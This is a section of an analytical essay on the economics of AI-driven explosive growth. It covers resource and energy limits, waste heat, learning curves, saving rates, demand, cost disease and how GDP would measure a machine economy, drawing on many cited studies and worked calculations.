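### Whether past shortages are a good guide

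Many have predicted that the economy would run out of some essential resource, but people have so far always found a way round the shortage. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) shows that the inflation-adjusted prices of copper, lead and zinc have swung widely but have had no clear long-run trend. The quality of copper ore has fallen, so mining technology must have improved enough to make up for it. Fossil fuels are a partial exception, because their price has risen by 1–2.5% a year since the Second World War, depending on the period.

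The most important example is Britain's escape from its dependence on land. Before the Industrial Revolution, land supplied food, timber, firewood and feed for working animals. When the population grew, each worker had less land, and wages tended to fall. Between 1750 and 1800, Britain's population grew by about 45%. In medieval times, growth on that scale would have cut wages by more than a quarter, but this time they stagnated, and after 1800 they rose quickly. Land rents stayed nearly flat, although growth in population and capital should have made land much more valuable. The most likely reason is coal, which provided energy without taking up much land. European cities near coalfields also grew faster than others, but only after 1750.

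This history supports the optimists because it shows that a new technology can remove a limit that had seemed permanent. But it also shows that resources have limited growth before. A shortage of land held incomes down for most of human history, and Britain escaped only once it had something to replace land with.

The stronger objection is that output could grow too fast for resource-saving technology to keep up. Past economies grew slowly enough for inventors to keep pace with the demand for resources. Suppose that energy-saving technology improves by 2.5% a year, as it did in the United States after 1973, and that output grows 14-fold. At 3% annual growth, this takes 89 years, by which time each unit of energy produces about nine times as much and the economy needs only 1.5 times as much energy. At 30% annual growth, it takes ten years, and the economy needs almost 11 times as much energy.

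Optimists can reply that progress depends on the amount of work put into it rather than the number of years that pass. Some of the extra machine labour that lets an economy grow at 30% a year can open mines, build power stations and research ways to save energy. The estimates by Hassler and colleagues give this some support, since they imply that fossil fuel efficiency would have improved by about 18% a year if all US research had gone into saving fossil fuel. Automated research might go faster still. But this extrapolates far beyond the data, and some processes, such as smelting aluminium, can't become many times more efficient because physics sets a minimum for the energy they need.

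Input-output calculations like Binder's make the optimists' reply fairly convincing for metals, since growth stays fast even if mining technology doesn't improve. The reply is weaker for energy, because the economy could not count on large energy savings in the first ten years and would have to build power stations almost as fast as everything else. Binder's figures suggest that it could, but only after a transition in which electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time.

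Erdil and Besiroglu try to estimate the probability of such a shortage. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since agriculture began, and they count one new bottleneck in that time, the slowdown in population growth. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another will appear before growth speeds up tenfold. One event is very little to base a probability on, and they put the chance that fixed inputs would prevent explosive growth well below 40%. They note that built-up land covers only about 1.5% of habitable land, and that energy use has even more room to expand. At 30% growth a year, output would increase a hundredfold in less than 18 years, so even a firm limit at that level would leave time for explosive growth.

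### How a shortage would show up

A rise in the resource share of income would probably be the earliest sign that natural resources would hold growth back. If everything except natural resources doubled, a share that started at 5% would rise to about 6% at an elasticity of substitution of 0.8, 10% at 0.5 and 21% at 0.3. Economists could tell these cases apart during the first doubling, long before the economy reached a ceiling. They would have to allow for any increase in the supply of resources and use several years of data, because a temporary jump in oil prices can also raise the share.

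Energy projects could provide evidence sooner. If automated crews could build solar farms with storage, or nuclear plants, for much less capital than Binder's 2030 figures assume, energy would be unlikely to keep growth below 30%. If costs stayed high, or new plants still took many years to build, Binder's growth rates would be too high even if robots could do every job. Evidence on how fast AI can improve energy efficiency would also help. A lasting increase in the rate of improvement from 2.5% to 10% a year would greatly weaken the objection that a fast-growing economy has no time to adapt.

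## How large a machine economy could get on Earth's energy

Energy limits how large a machine economy could become as well as how fast it could grow. Davidson and Hadshar make a short estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* of how many robots the Earth could power. Sunlight reaches the planet at a rate of about 2 × 10^17 watts. If robots used 5% of it, and each robot ran on 100 watts, about what a human body uses, there would be enough energy for

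(2 × 10^17 × 0.05) ÷ 100 = 10^14 robots.

That is 100 trillion, or about 12,000 for every person alive. The researcher Carl Shulman gave nearly the same figures earlier in the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. He calculated that 5–10% of the sunlight comes to about a million watts per person, enough to run 10,000 human-sized robots, or 50,000 computers that each matched a human brain and used the same 20 watts. The two estimates share their inputs, so their agreement adds little support.

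The estimate is more an energy budget than a description of a possible world. A hundred trillion robots would mean two for every three square metres of land. At 60 kilograms each, they would weigh 6 trillion tonnes. That is over twenty times the iron resources that Binder lists in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4* (2026), so most of them could not be made of steel. Davidson and Hadshar reply that the human body shows what nature can build from common elements such as carbon.

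### What a robot would need

The 100 watts allowed for each robot is the most doubtful input. Shulman compares the computing power of a brain to that of Nvidia's H100 chip, which draws up to 700 watts. With chips like that, thinking alone would take seven times the power allowed for the whole robot. If the body used another 80 watts, the same sunlight would run about 13 trillion robots. The human brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody knows how long engineers would need to match that.

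People also use far more than 100 watts each once we count the economy that supports them. The world uses about 20 terawatts (trillion watts), or 2,400 watts per person, much of it for factories, furnaces and vehicles. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their calculation leaves out equipment other than robots. If each robot needed as much energy in total as a person does today, there would be enough for about 4 trillion robots, or 500 per person. Robots don't need heated homes, but they would work day and night, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

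Even if these corrections cut the estimate by a factor of a hundred, the Earth could still power a trillion robots, about 120 for every person.

### How much sunlight people could collect

Using 5% of the sunlight would mean covering about half of the Earth's surface, including much of the ocean, with solar panels. Air and clouds block much of the light, and panels waste most of the rest. Binder calculates that thin plastic solar panels on all the world's land would deliver 6,000 terawatts, but the robots in the estimate need 10,000.

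MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also expect industry to double many times before it runs out of energy or minerals, because people use so little of what is available. Present energy use equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. They say people could use a hundred times as much energy by capturing the light on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts.

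That area is too small for real panels. The calculation assumes 500 watts per square metre and no losses, whereas Binder's panels would deliver an average of about 40. A hundredfold increase would therefore take about 14% of the oceans or a third of all land. The area needed would be somewhat less than this, because a unit of electricity can replace more than one unit of fuel energy. There would still be room for a much larger economy, but the panels would cover enough of the Earth for people to notice them.

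### Waste heat

Nuclear power could supply energy without covering the land, but it would heat the planet. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, including the electricity that runs a motor or a chip. Earth can shed this heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature.

Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or roughly 121,000 terawatts, and reflects the rest. One percent of the absorbed sunlight is about 1,200 terawatts, 60 times present energy use. If nuclear plants released that much heat, Earth would have to radiate 1% more, and its temperature in kelvin would have to rise by a factor of

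1.01^(1/4) = 1.0025.

Earth radiates to space like an object at about 255 kelvin, or −18°C, though the greenhouse effect keeps the surface warmer. A 0.25% increase on 255 kelvin is about 0.6 degrees, and the surface would warm by roughly the same amount before feedbacks. Extra water vapour and other feedbacks would probably at least double that.

The table compares the land that solar panels would take with the warming from non-solar energy.

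| Energy use (today = 1) | Terawatts | Share of land under Binder's panels, if all solar | Warming before feedbacks, if all non-solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 3% | 0.1°C |
| 60 | 1,200 | 20% | 0.6°C |
| 100 | 2,000 | 33% | 1.0°C |
| 300 | 6,000 | 100% | 3.1°C |
| 500 | 10,000 | More than all of it | 5.1°C |

Binder thinks roughly tenfold growth would give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. That much growth would therefore be fairly easy on either measure. The 100 trillion robots would use 500 times today's energy. If fusion powered them, their waste heat would warm the world by about 5 degrees before counting feedbacks. Shulman considers waste heat the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around.

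Solar power usually adds little heat to Earth because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. A panel turns some of that light into electricity, which becomes heat wherever people use it, so the total hardly changes. Panels on bright ground add more. If sand reflects 35% of the light and a panel reflects only 10%, the covered ground absorbs 90% of the light instead of 65%. The difference is about as much as a good panel converts to electricity, so a desert solar farm could add about one unit of heat for each unit of electricity, compared with about three for a nuclear plant. Panels on the dark ocean would add very little.

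Even solar power stops being an advantage if growth continues long enough. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that a planet like Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years if energy use grew by around 1% a year, whether the energy came from the star or from the planet itself. Growth of 1% a year for 1,000 years multiplies energy use about 21,000 times, to more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. People would then have to bring some of the energy down from space, which would add heat just as nuclear power does.

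### How soon growth would reach the limits

A thousand years is a long time, but growth at the rates in this debate would take far less. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use the formula

years to a limit = ln(limit ÷ present use) ÷ growth rate.

Present energy use is estimated at 633 exajoules a year, or 20 terawatts. The sunlight that reaches Earth is about 8,600 times as much. Energy use could therefore double about 13 times before it equalled all of this sunlight, or between 12 and 13 times before it equalled the part that Earth absorbs. It would reach the 5% that Davidson and Hadshar allow for robots after about nine doublings.

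The next table shows how long growth would take to reach three levels at different doubling times. The one-year doubling time comes from *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, and the six-month one is the middle of the range in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*. The 21-month doubling time is based on Binder's rate, adjusted for clean power and construction delays.

| Doubling time of energy use | Years to 60 times today's use | Years to 300 times (panels on all land) | Years to 8,600 times (all sunlight) |
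|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% a year) | 136 | 190 | 302 |
| 4.6 years (15% a year) | 27 | 38 | 60 |
| 2.6 years (30% a year, explosive growth) | 16 | 22 | 35 |
| 21 months | 10 | 14 | 23 |
| 1 year | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| 6 months | 3 | 4 | 7 |

If energy use kept pace with output, explosive growth on Earth could last a couple of decades at most before solar panels covered all the land. The fastest rows leave out the slow start in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, but adding those few years would hardly change this conclusion.

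Nachtrieb and Smith take their 15% growth rate from the recent growth in AI's electricity use. The world's electricity use has grown by about 3% a year, and growth of 15% would reach every limit in a fifth of the time. They calculate that non-solar energy would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in about 67 years at 15% growth, compared with 333 years at 3%. The oceans would boil before the fuel ran out. They contain enough deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fusion plants could burn, to last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, or 147 years at 15% growth.

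The 67-year figure overstates the time available in one respect, because the planet would be unfit for people long before water boiled. Energy use would reach 60 times today's level in 27 years. But the calculation also applies 15% annual growth to all energy use from the start, while AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. At 15% a year, AI's electricity use would take about 40 years to equal the world's present energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith also simulate AI's demand growing by 15% a year and other demand by 2%, in which case solar panels cover the Earth's surface around 2100.

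Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially at its current pace, thermodynamics will limit AI in the coming decades more than data or capital will. That timing seems too early for the planet as a whole unless AI's electricity use grows faster than 15% a year. At 15%, AI alone would take nearly 70 years to release heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

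### How fast the last doublings could be

Doubling times could also get shorter as the economy grew, because costs tend to fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles (a pattern called a learning curve). If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories could make twice as many, and the number of robots would double in half the time.

Davidson and Hadshar collected estimates of how many times production must double to halve costs. The figure is about 3 for the economy as a whole, 1 to 10 for chemicals, 2 to 10 for energy and 0.2 for computer chips. They expect 1 to 5 for robots, but have no robot data they trust. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, the price of solar panels fell more than 200-fold while installed capacity grew more than 100,000-fold, which works out to a little over 2 doublings per halving.

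Suppose the economy takes a year to double at first and costs halve every three doublings. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. The economy then reaches about 500 times its original size in five and a quarter years, instead of the nine it would take if costs stayed constant. Even an unlimited number of doublings would take only six years, so the speed of the last doublings barely affects when the economy reaches its ceiling.

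Davidson and Hadshar still ask how fast those last doublings could be. They estimate that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025, so reaching 100 trillion means increasing production a billionfold. If costs halve every n doublings, then

final doubling time = first doubling time ÷ (growth in production)^(1/n).

Small differences in n have enormous effects because it is in the exponent. The table's middle column applies the formula to their billionfold increase, and the right-hand column to a 500-fold increase. The smaller increase is probably more realistic for factories, mines and power stations, because the world already has so many of them.

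| Doublings needed to halve costs | Final doubling time, robots only | Final doubling time, other equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 days | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 9 hours | 6.5 weeks |
| 1 | 0.03 seconds | 17 hours |

Davidson and Hadshar do not believe the extreme results. They suggest days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They also warn that equipment with a less favourable learning curve could delay overall growth, and the right-hand column shows how much difference this could make.

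Learning curves are also poor evidence over such a wide range. The curve for solar panels covers a 100,000-fold increase in production over about half a century, while the robot estimate needs a curve to hold over a billion-fold increase within a few years. Some learning takes time as well as production, since engineers have to see how a machine wears before they can improve it. One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* made a similar point about shortages, replying that the economy has grown only 10,000- to 100,000-fold in the past 10,000 years, so its success in avoiding them is weak evidence about much larger increases.

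Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, accept that fruit flies prove fast reproduction is possible, but consider them weak evidence about industry. They prefer Binder's approach of designing a power system and calculating how quickly it could produce the energy needed to build another. This energy payback time limits growth. If a solar farm's payback time is ten days, an economy that depends on such farms can't double in less than about seven days, even if nothing else slows it.

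In Binder's tables, today's solar farms take about 1.6 years to generate as much energy as it took to build them, mostly because manufacturers build panels to last for decades. Binder's design instead uses a thin plastic film that lasts one year, with iron-air batteries for the night. With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, it would generate the energy needed to build it in about ten days. Counting the factories that make it and the time they take to build, Binder estimates that the system could double in 16 days. Doubling times for four versions of the design range from 9 to 23 days.

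These figures rule out the more extreme results from learning curves, such as a panel that reproduces itself in 0.03 seconds, at least for an economy that runs on solar power. Binder's panel alone needs 28 hours to produce the energy that goes into making it. Practice could not reduce this below about 9 hours, the time needed if every process used the least energy that thermodynamics allows.

The whole economy would probably take longer to double than its power supply. Binder's design relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and it doesn't establish how fast factories could make robots and chips. Binder finds that, once industry has dropped everything it needs only for human workers, free energy would cut the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to between five and six. Doubling in weeks would therefore require similar redesigns of machine tools, steelworks and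 much else.

### Energy beyond Earth

Moving industry into space would make far more energy available. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing 0.1% of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would provide more than a billion times the energy people use now. Computers could stay in orbit and send only their results to Earth, as Shulman suggests, so their heat would not reach the ground.

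Exponential growth would use up even this energy fairly soon. At 15% a year, Nachtrieb and Smith's formula gives about 200 years until people use the Sun's entire output. Continuing to grow at that rate would then require reaching other stars, and the edge of the settled region would have to move faster than light once it was 20 light years away. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would benefit from the conclusion that industry must move to space, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

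It is much less clear how quickly anyone could build collectors on this scale. Denain and Ho observe that people often predict swarms of solar collectors around the Sun within a few years of automated AI research, but that hardly anyone has worked out how hard they would be to build. The energy available in space is therefore good evidence that Earth's energy limit need not be permanent, but it gives very little support to the claim that growth would continue without a pause.

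### Growth without more energy

If energy use stopped growing, further economic growth would have to come from efficiency. Nachtrieb and Smith report that world energy use grew by 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024. World output grew by a little over 3% a year, so output per unit of energy rose by about 1% a year. At that pace, output would take about 70 years to double.

Automated research could speed this up, but less for metals. According to Binder, the best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the theoretical minimum energy, so even perfect plants could make only about twice as much metal from the same energy.

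Output could also become more valuable to people without taking more energy to produce, for example through better medicines or designs. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) questions whether knowledge can be an unlimited source of growth. It cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued that producing knowledge takes resources and brings diminishing returns. That is a good reason to doubt that such growth could go on forever, but it doesn't show how far it could go.

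Computing has more room to improve its energy efficiency than metalworking does. If a 700-watt chip's work could be done on 20 watts, the power a human brain uses, the same energy would allow 35 times as much thinking, and engineers might eventually do better than the brain. An economy that consisted mostly of computing could therefore keep growing for some time after its energy supply stopped growing. At 30% a year, though, growth would use up a 35-fold gain in less than 14 years.

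## Whether the output would be reinvested, and whether GDP would count it

The highest growth rates in this debate come from assuming that the machines' owners reinvest everything. Real owners would want to live better as they got richer. How much they would consume depends on their preferences, and industrial data provide very little evidence about those.

### How much people would save

Economists usually start from the Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

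growth of consumption = (return on capital − impatience) ÷ θ.

Impatience is the discount people apply to consumption for each year they wait for it, often put at 1% or 2%. θ (theta) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If θ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if θ is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. A high return makes saving more rewarding, but it also means people will soon be rich and have less use for an extra dollar. A higher θ makes the second effect stronger, so people save less.

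If all output is reinvested, Binder's main estimate is growth of 0.59 a year, which is also the return a machine would earn. If people consume part of the output, the estimates range from 0.32 to 0.57, or a doubling every 15 to 26 months. The table applies the rule to a return of 0.59 and impatience of 2%.

| θ | Share of net output reinvested | Growth rate | Growth over a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
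| 1 | 97% | 0.57 | 77% | 1.2 years |
| 1.5 | 64% | 0.38 | 46% | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 48% | 0.29 | 33% | 2.4 years |
| 3 | 32% | 0.19 | 21% | 3.6 years |

With returns this high, impatience hardly matters, and people reinvest roughly 1/θ of what is left after replacing worn-out machines. Growth is then explosive if θ is below about 2.2. Economists commonly use values between 1 and 3, so the rule doesn't settle whether growth would be explosive. If clean power and construction delays lower the return to about 0.4, growth is explosive only if θ is below 1.5.

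Binder also calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, and that the goods and services going to people would double just as often. That seems a little fast, because halving investment in an economy that grows at 0.59 a year would lengthen the doubling time to over two years. The 20-month figure is presumably based on a higher growth rate.

Binder doubts that the Ramsey framework, or any other single model, describes how people would save in such a world. An arms race could push saving up, while fear of a catastrophe would give people a reason to spend now. The transition from today's economy depends less on how much people save. In Binder's model, with plants running round the clock and no construction delays, energy output doubles in under six years even if people consume 80% of GDP.

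### One technology and two growth rates

The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde's *Saving for the Machines* (2026) focuses on the role of saving in a model of automation where some households save and others live hand to mouth. In the main result, reported in EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), growth reaches 11.7% a year in one simulation if households choose the saving rate that is best for them. With the same technology, growth is 2.2% if saving stays at 23%, the model's figure for the United States in 2025.

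Saving rises in the model mainly because automation moves income from workers to the owners of capital. The economist Nicholas Kaldor had linked a country's saving to its mix of wages and profits in 1955, as *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) recounts. Suppose that workers save 5% of their wages and owners save half of their profits. With a labour share of 60%, the economy saves

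0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%.

If the labour share falls to 10%, the saving rate rises to 45.5% even though nobody's saving habits change, and if the labour share falls to zero, the saving rate reaches 50%. In a fully automated economy with a capital-output ratio of 3 and depreciation of 5%, a saving rate of 23% gives growth of 2.7% a year, and a rate of 50% gives 11.7%. Fairly ordinary numbers can therefore produce a gap of that size, though these are not Fernández-Villaverde's inputs.

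The case with fixed saving seems less likely, because it requires owners to save a smaller fraction of their income just as their income soars. But governments might move the economy towards it by taxing owners to support other households. Fernández-Villaverde estimates that hand-to-mouth households would suffer a loss equivalent to between two-fifths and two-thirds of their consumption. Keeping their consumption on its old trend for a while would cost up to a fifth of GDP. If owners in the example above paid a fifth of GDP in tax and covered half of it by saving less, the saving rate would fall from 50% to 40%, and growth from 11.7% to 8.3%. This slowdown would be a real loss, but a modest one compared with the losses the support would prevent.

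*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* examines whether saving from the machine economy's own income would cover the investment it needs to keep expanding. Until it does, that expansion depends on money from the rest of the economy and could stop if investors changed their minds.

### Who would buy the output

Higher saving helps growth only if firms invest the money, and Moll and Imas doubt that firms would find enough buyers to make investing worthwhile. The shift of income from workers to owners that raises saving also reduces consumer spending, because workers spend a larger share of their income.

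In the same example, with output of 100 and a labour share of 60%, workers spend 57 and owners spend 20, which leaves 23 for investment. If the labour share drops to 10%, workers spend 9.5 and owners 45, so consumption falls from 77 to 54.5. Firms then have to invest 45.5 to keep output at 100. If they keep investing 23 because they see consumer demand falling, 22.5 units go unsold and the economy slumps.

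*Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2017) showed that under some conditions smart machines can undermine their own customer base in this way, so that more supply eventually leads to less demand. It also found that well-designed redistribution could prevent this. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) concludes that advances in AI may cause a slump, but that a central bank can turn it into a boom by making borrowing cheap enough, although AI makes the bank's job harder in the short run. Imas's essay *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* treats an outright fall in output as unlikely because it would take extreme assumptions. Under weaker assumptions, low demand could still push growth towards the low end of current forecasts. A sovereign wealth fund that gave everybody a stake in the machines would help by giving some of the profits to people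 who would spend them.

The main reply is that firms can sell to one another instead of to households. A steelworks can sell steel to machine shops, which can sell machines to steelworks and power stations. Most of Binder's fastest-growing economy consists of construction, machinery, metals and other industries that sell to one another. In the example, firms would buy the 22.5 unsold units as soon as they expected new machines to earn a good return.

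This answers the worry about a lack of customers as long as somebody wants what the machines will eventually provide. An owner who never plans to consume more, and wants nothing else that wealth can buy, has no reason to double the number of factories. The dispute is then about owners' wants rather than workers' incomes.

### Whether people would ever have enough

If people had everything they wanted, output would stop growing even though it could grow faster than ever. A household has little use for a tenth refrigerator and may eventually have little use for another robot servant.

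Binder accepts that demand could eventually run out but thinks it would take a while. A tenfold increase in physical output would let everybody live like a wealthy American, but that figure leaves out things that cheap production would make newly affordable, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. Poorer people also have many ordinary things to buy first.

An economy growing 30% a year would reach ten times today's output in under nine years, and one that doubled every year would do so in a little over three. Satiation is therefore little reason to think explosive growth could not begin, but it is a fairly good reason to think such growth might not last for decades if consumption were its only purpose. Health could be an exception, since most people would keep paying for a longer life long after they had enough material goods.

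Rivalry could also drive reinvestment. Binder argues that the countries and companies that control the machines would reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind. If two countries start with equal industry, and one's doubles every year while the other's doubles every 20 months, the first will have four times as much after five years. A government that feared such a gap might build factories that its citizens had no use for. Weapons, unlike refrigerators, stay valuable to a country that already has plenty, because their value depends on how many its rival has.

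Present behaviour only weakly supports this argument. Most countries spend only a few percent of GDP on their armed forces in peacetime, and large companies with powerful competitors still pay dividends. But as long as factories need workers, countries gain much less by outinvesting a rival than they would under full automation. Treaties could also limit reinvestment, though each side would have to trust the other to comply.

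### Spending moves to what machines do not make

People could also keep spending freely, but on other things. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs that resist automation, goods that need scarce materials, and "relational goods", which people value because another person provides them. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to relational goods. The same forces that once moved 40% of American workers off farms would then move people out of work that machines can do.

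The result is Baumol's cost disease. Weak links limit what the economy can produce, but cost disease can slow GDP growth even when nothing limits the factories. Suppose people at first spend half their money on machine-made goods and half on services from other people, with an elasticity of substitution between them of 0.5. The quantity of services stays fixed, while the quantity of machine-made goods doubles every year and people consume all of them.

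| Year | Machine-made goods | Share of spending on them | GDP | GDP growth over the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 1.78 | 11% |
| 4 | 16 | 6% | 1.88 | 6% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 1.94 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 2.00 | 0.1% |

Machine-made goods get cheaper faster than people buy more of them, so total spending on them falls. GDP growth is roughly the growth of each product weighted by its share of spending, so the fastest-growing product ends up with almost no weight. After ten years the factories make a thousand times as much, but GDP has not quite doubled. If everyone who used to work in the factories moved into services and the quantity of services doubled as a result, GDP could reach four times its original level, still far less than the thousandfold increase in factory output.

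The outcome depends on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 2, machine-made goods would take up 85% of spending by year five, and GDP growth would approach the factories' growth rate. Farming and manufacturing have taken up a shrinking share of spending in the past, which favours the lower value for broad groups of goods. New products could change this, because people might spend the money they no longer need for food or furniture on something that machines have only just become able to make.

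Binder agrees that human services will become expensive relative to manufactured goods, but argues that this does not stop anyone from building more factories. That is correct, but the last two columns of the table show a different quantity.

### What GDP would record

GDP uses prices to add up different goods and services, so a large change in prices makes the total ambiguous. In year five of the example, the economy produces 32 times as many machine-made goods as at the start and the same amount of services. Its total output is 16.5 times as large when measured at the original prices, but only 3% larger at year-five prices. The table's figure of 1.94 comes from updating the prices continuously, which statistical agencies approximate by updating them often. All three calculations are correct, but each is little help in estimating how many tanks or houses the economy could build.

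Binder therefore does not try to convert the results into GDP. Goods would become exponentially cheap once machines made everything, which would distort the prices that any conversion relies on. Binder also considers physical output a better guide to military power, employment and material abundance. This choice is reasonable, but it means that Binder's growth rates are not forecasts of GDP growth and are not directly comparable with today's 3%.

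Measured growth in AI output depends heavily on how fast prices are estimated to fall. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing rose 2.4-fold, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. To convert spending into a quantity of output, they measure how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance falls. The price per token, a fragment of text, falls by 97% a year, but models also write longer answers, so the effective price falls by 94%. On that basis, the output of models in use grew about 39-fold in a year. Statistical agencies rarely record price declines of more than 20–30% a year, even for fast-moving technology. With a decline of that size, the same spending would imply that output grew 3- to 3.5-fold.

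Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that a model that does 16 times as much on a benchmark for the same money may not be worth 16 times as much. Their larger figure probably overstates economic value. The official approach could still miss a lot, and Moll and Imas agree that GDP may not fully capture how much AI improves people's lives.

### Two islands

Reviewing Davidson's report, Anton Korinek asked "growth in what?" Official accounts measure goods that people consume and equipment that lasts several years. A server farm counts as new equipment, but most of what an AI system uses day to day, such as electricity and maintenance, counts as an intermediate good and is left out of the total.

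Korinek illustrated the problem with two islands that trade with each other. Humans live on one, where technology barely changes, and AIs live on the other, where it doubles every year. The humans sell oil to the AIs and buy impressive services in return, but those services are only a small part of what they consume, and energy gets more expensive for them as the AIs buy more of it. Human GDP grows modestly while AI GDP almost doubles every year, and this can continue indefinitely. Korinek regarded an AI take-off with a relatively stagnant human economy as one of the central scenarios, and added that real human GDP might even fall if AI made scarce resources expensive enough.

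Korinek and McKelvey have since tried to measure the second island. They treat electricity and hardware as imports into the AI economy, the answers that people pay for as its exports, and the training of new models as its investment. By this measure, US AI GDP grew by more than 2,500% in both 2024 and 2025, while ordinary GDP grew moderately. The early pattern resembles the example, although the AI GDP figure is subject to all the same doubts about how to price AI's output.

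The example fits an economy of software and computing better than one of factories. Statisticians count a new robot, power station or steelworks as investment, even if it never makes anything for a person. If owners spent half of national income on new machines, and the quantity they bought grew by 60% a year, that alone would add about 30 percentage points to GDP growth. Falling prices would not remove the effect, because owners would still spend the same share of income on machines. So GDP will show much of the growth if people reinvest heavily. The two measures diverge most when people consume the machines' output, or when AI improves without needing much new equipment.

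### Which claims are about which measure

Some of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing claims about different quantities.

| Claim | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Binder: output could double about once a year | Physical output, with energy as the best single proxy |
| Davidson: growth could exceed 30% a year | World GDP |
| Moll and Imas: 4–5% is a reasonable baseline | GDP in advanced economies over the next 10–15 years |
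| The bet with MacAskill: growth of 15% within a year by the end of 2033 | US GDP per person, adjusted for inflation |
| Korinek: AI takes off while people's economy stagnates | AI GDP and human GDP, separately |
| Trammell and Korinek: growth approaches sA − d | Output of a single good, for which physical output and GDP are the same |

Binder and Moll could both be right under the terms of their bet, which Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reprints. If machine-made goods in the cost disease example had started at 15% of spending instead of half, GDP growth would have peaked at 8% in the first year and then declined. Moll's side would have won even though the factories' output rose 32-fold in five years. The single-good models cannot represent this outcome, which is a serious gap in the usual growth-theory case for explosive GDP.

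The simplest way to distinguish these claims would be to compare physical quantities with GDP. If electricity generation and metal production doubled in four years while GDP grew by 4% a year, Binder would be right about industry, and Moll and Imas would be right about GDP. If neither physical production nor GDP sped up after robots could do most work, low investment or weak demand would be a likely cause. The share of spending on automated products would show whether cost disease was occurring, as long as statisticians separated consumption from investment.

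Any change in saving should be visible earlier, because capital's share of US income has already been rising. Economists can check whether national saving rises with it, as Fernández-Villaverde's model implies, or stays near its old level.

Interest rates offer a more contested test. Read backwards, the Ramsey rule gives the return people need if they expect to get richer:

return = impatience + θ × growth.

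With θ at 1 and impatience at 2%, expected growth of 15% a year requires a return of 17%. In Fernández-Villaverde's model, the yield on ten-year bonds after inflation rises from 5.1% to 13.6% when automation arrives. The actual US yield on 20 October 2026 was 2.77%, according to EconoTimes. Bond investors therefore do not seem to expect growth close to the model's over the next ten years.

But yields on safe bonds may be a poor guide to expected growth when growth is very uncertain. Wachter and Wachter infer from AI investment an expected long-run growth rate of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. In their calculation, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares by about three points. Investors who think AI might disappoint will pay a lot for an asset that pays out either way, which keeps its yield down.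 A low yield on safe bonds is therefore compatible with expecting fairly fast growth, and a jump of eight points would be strong evidence that investors had become confident of such growth.
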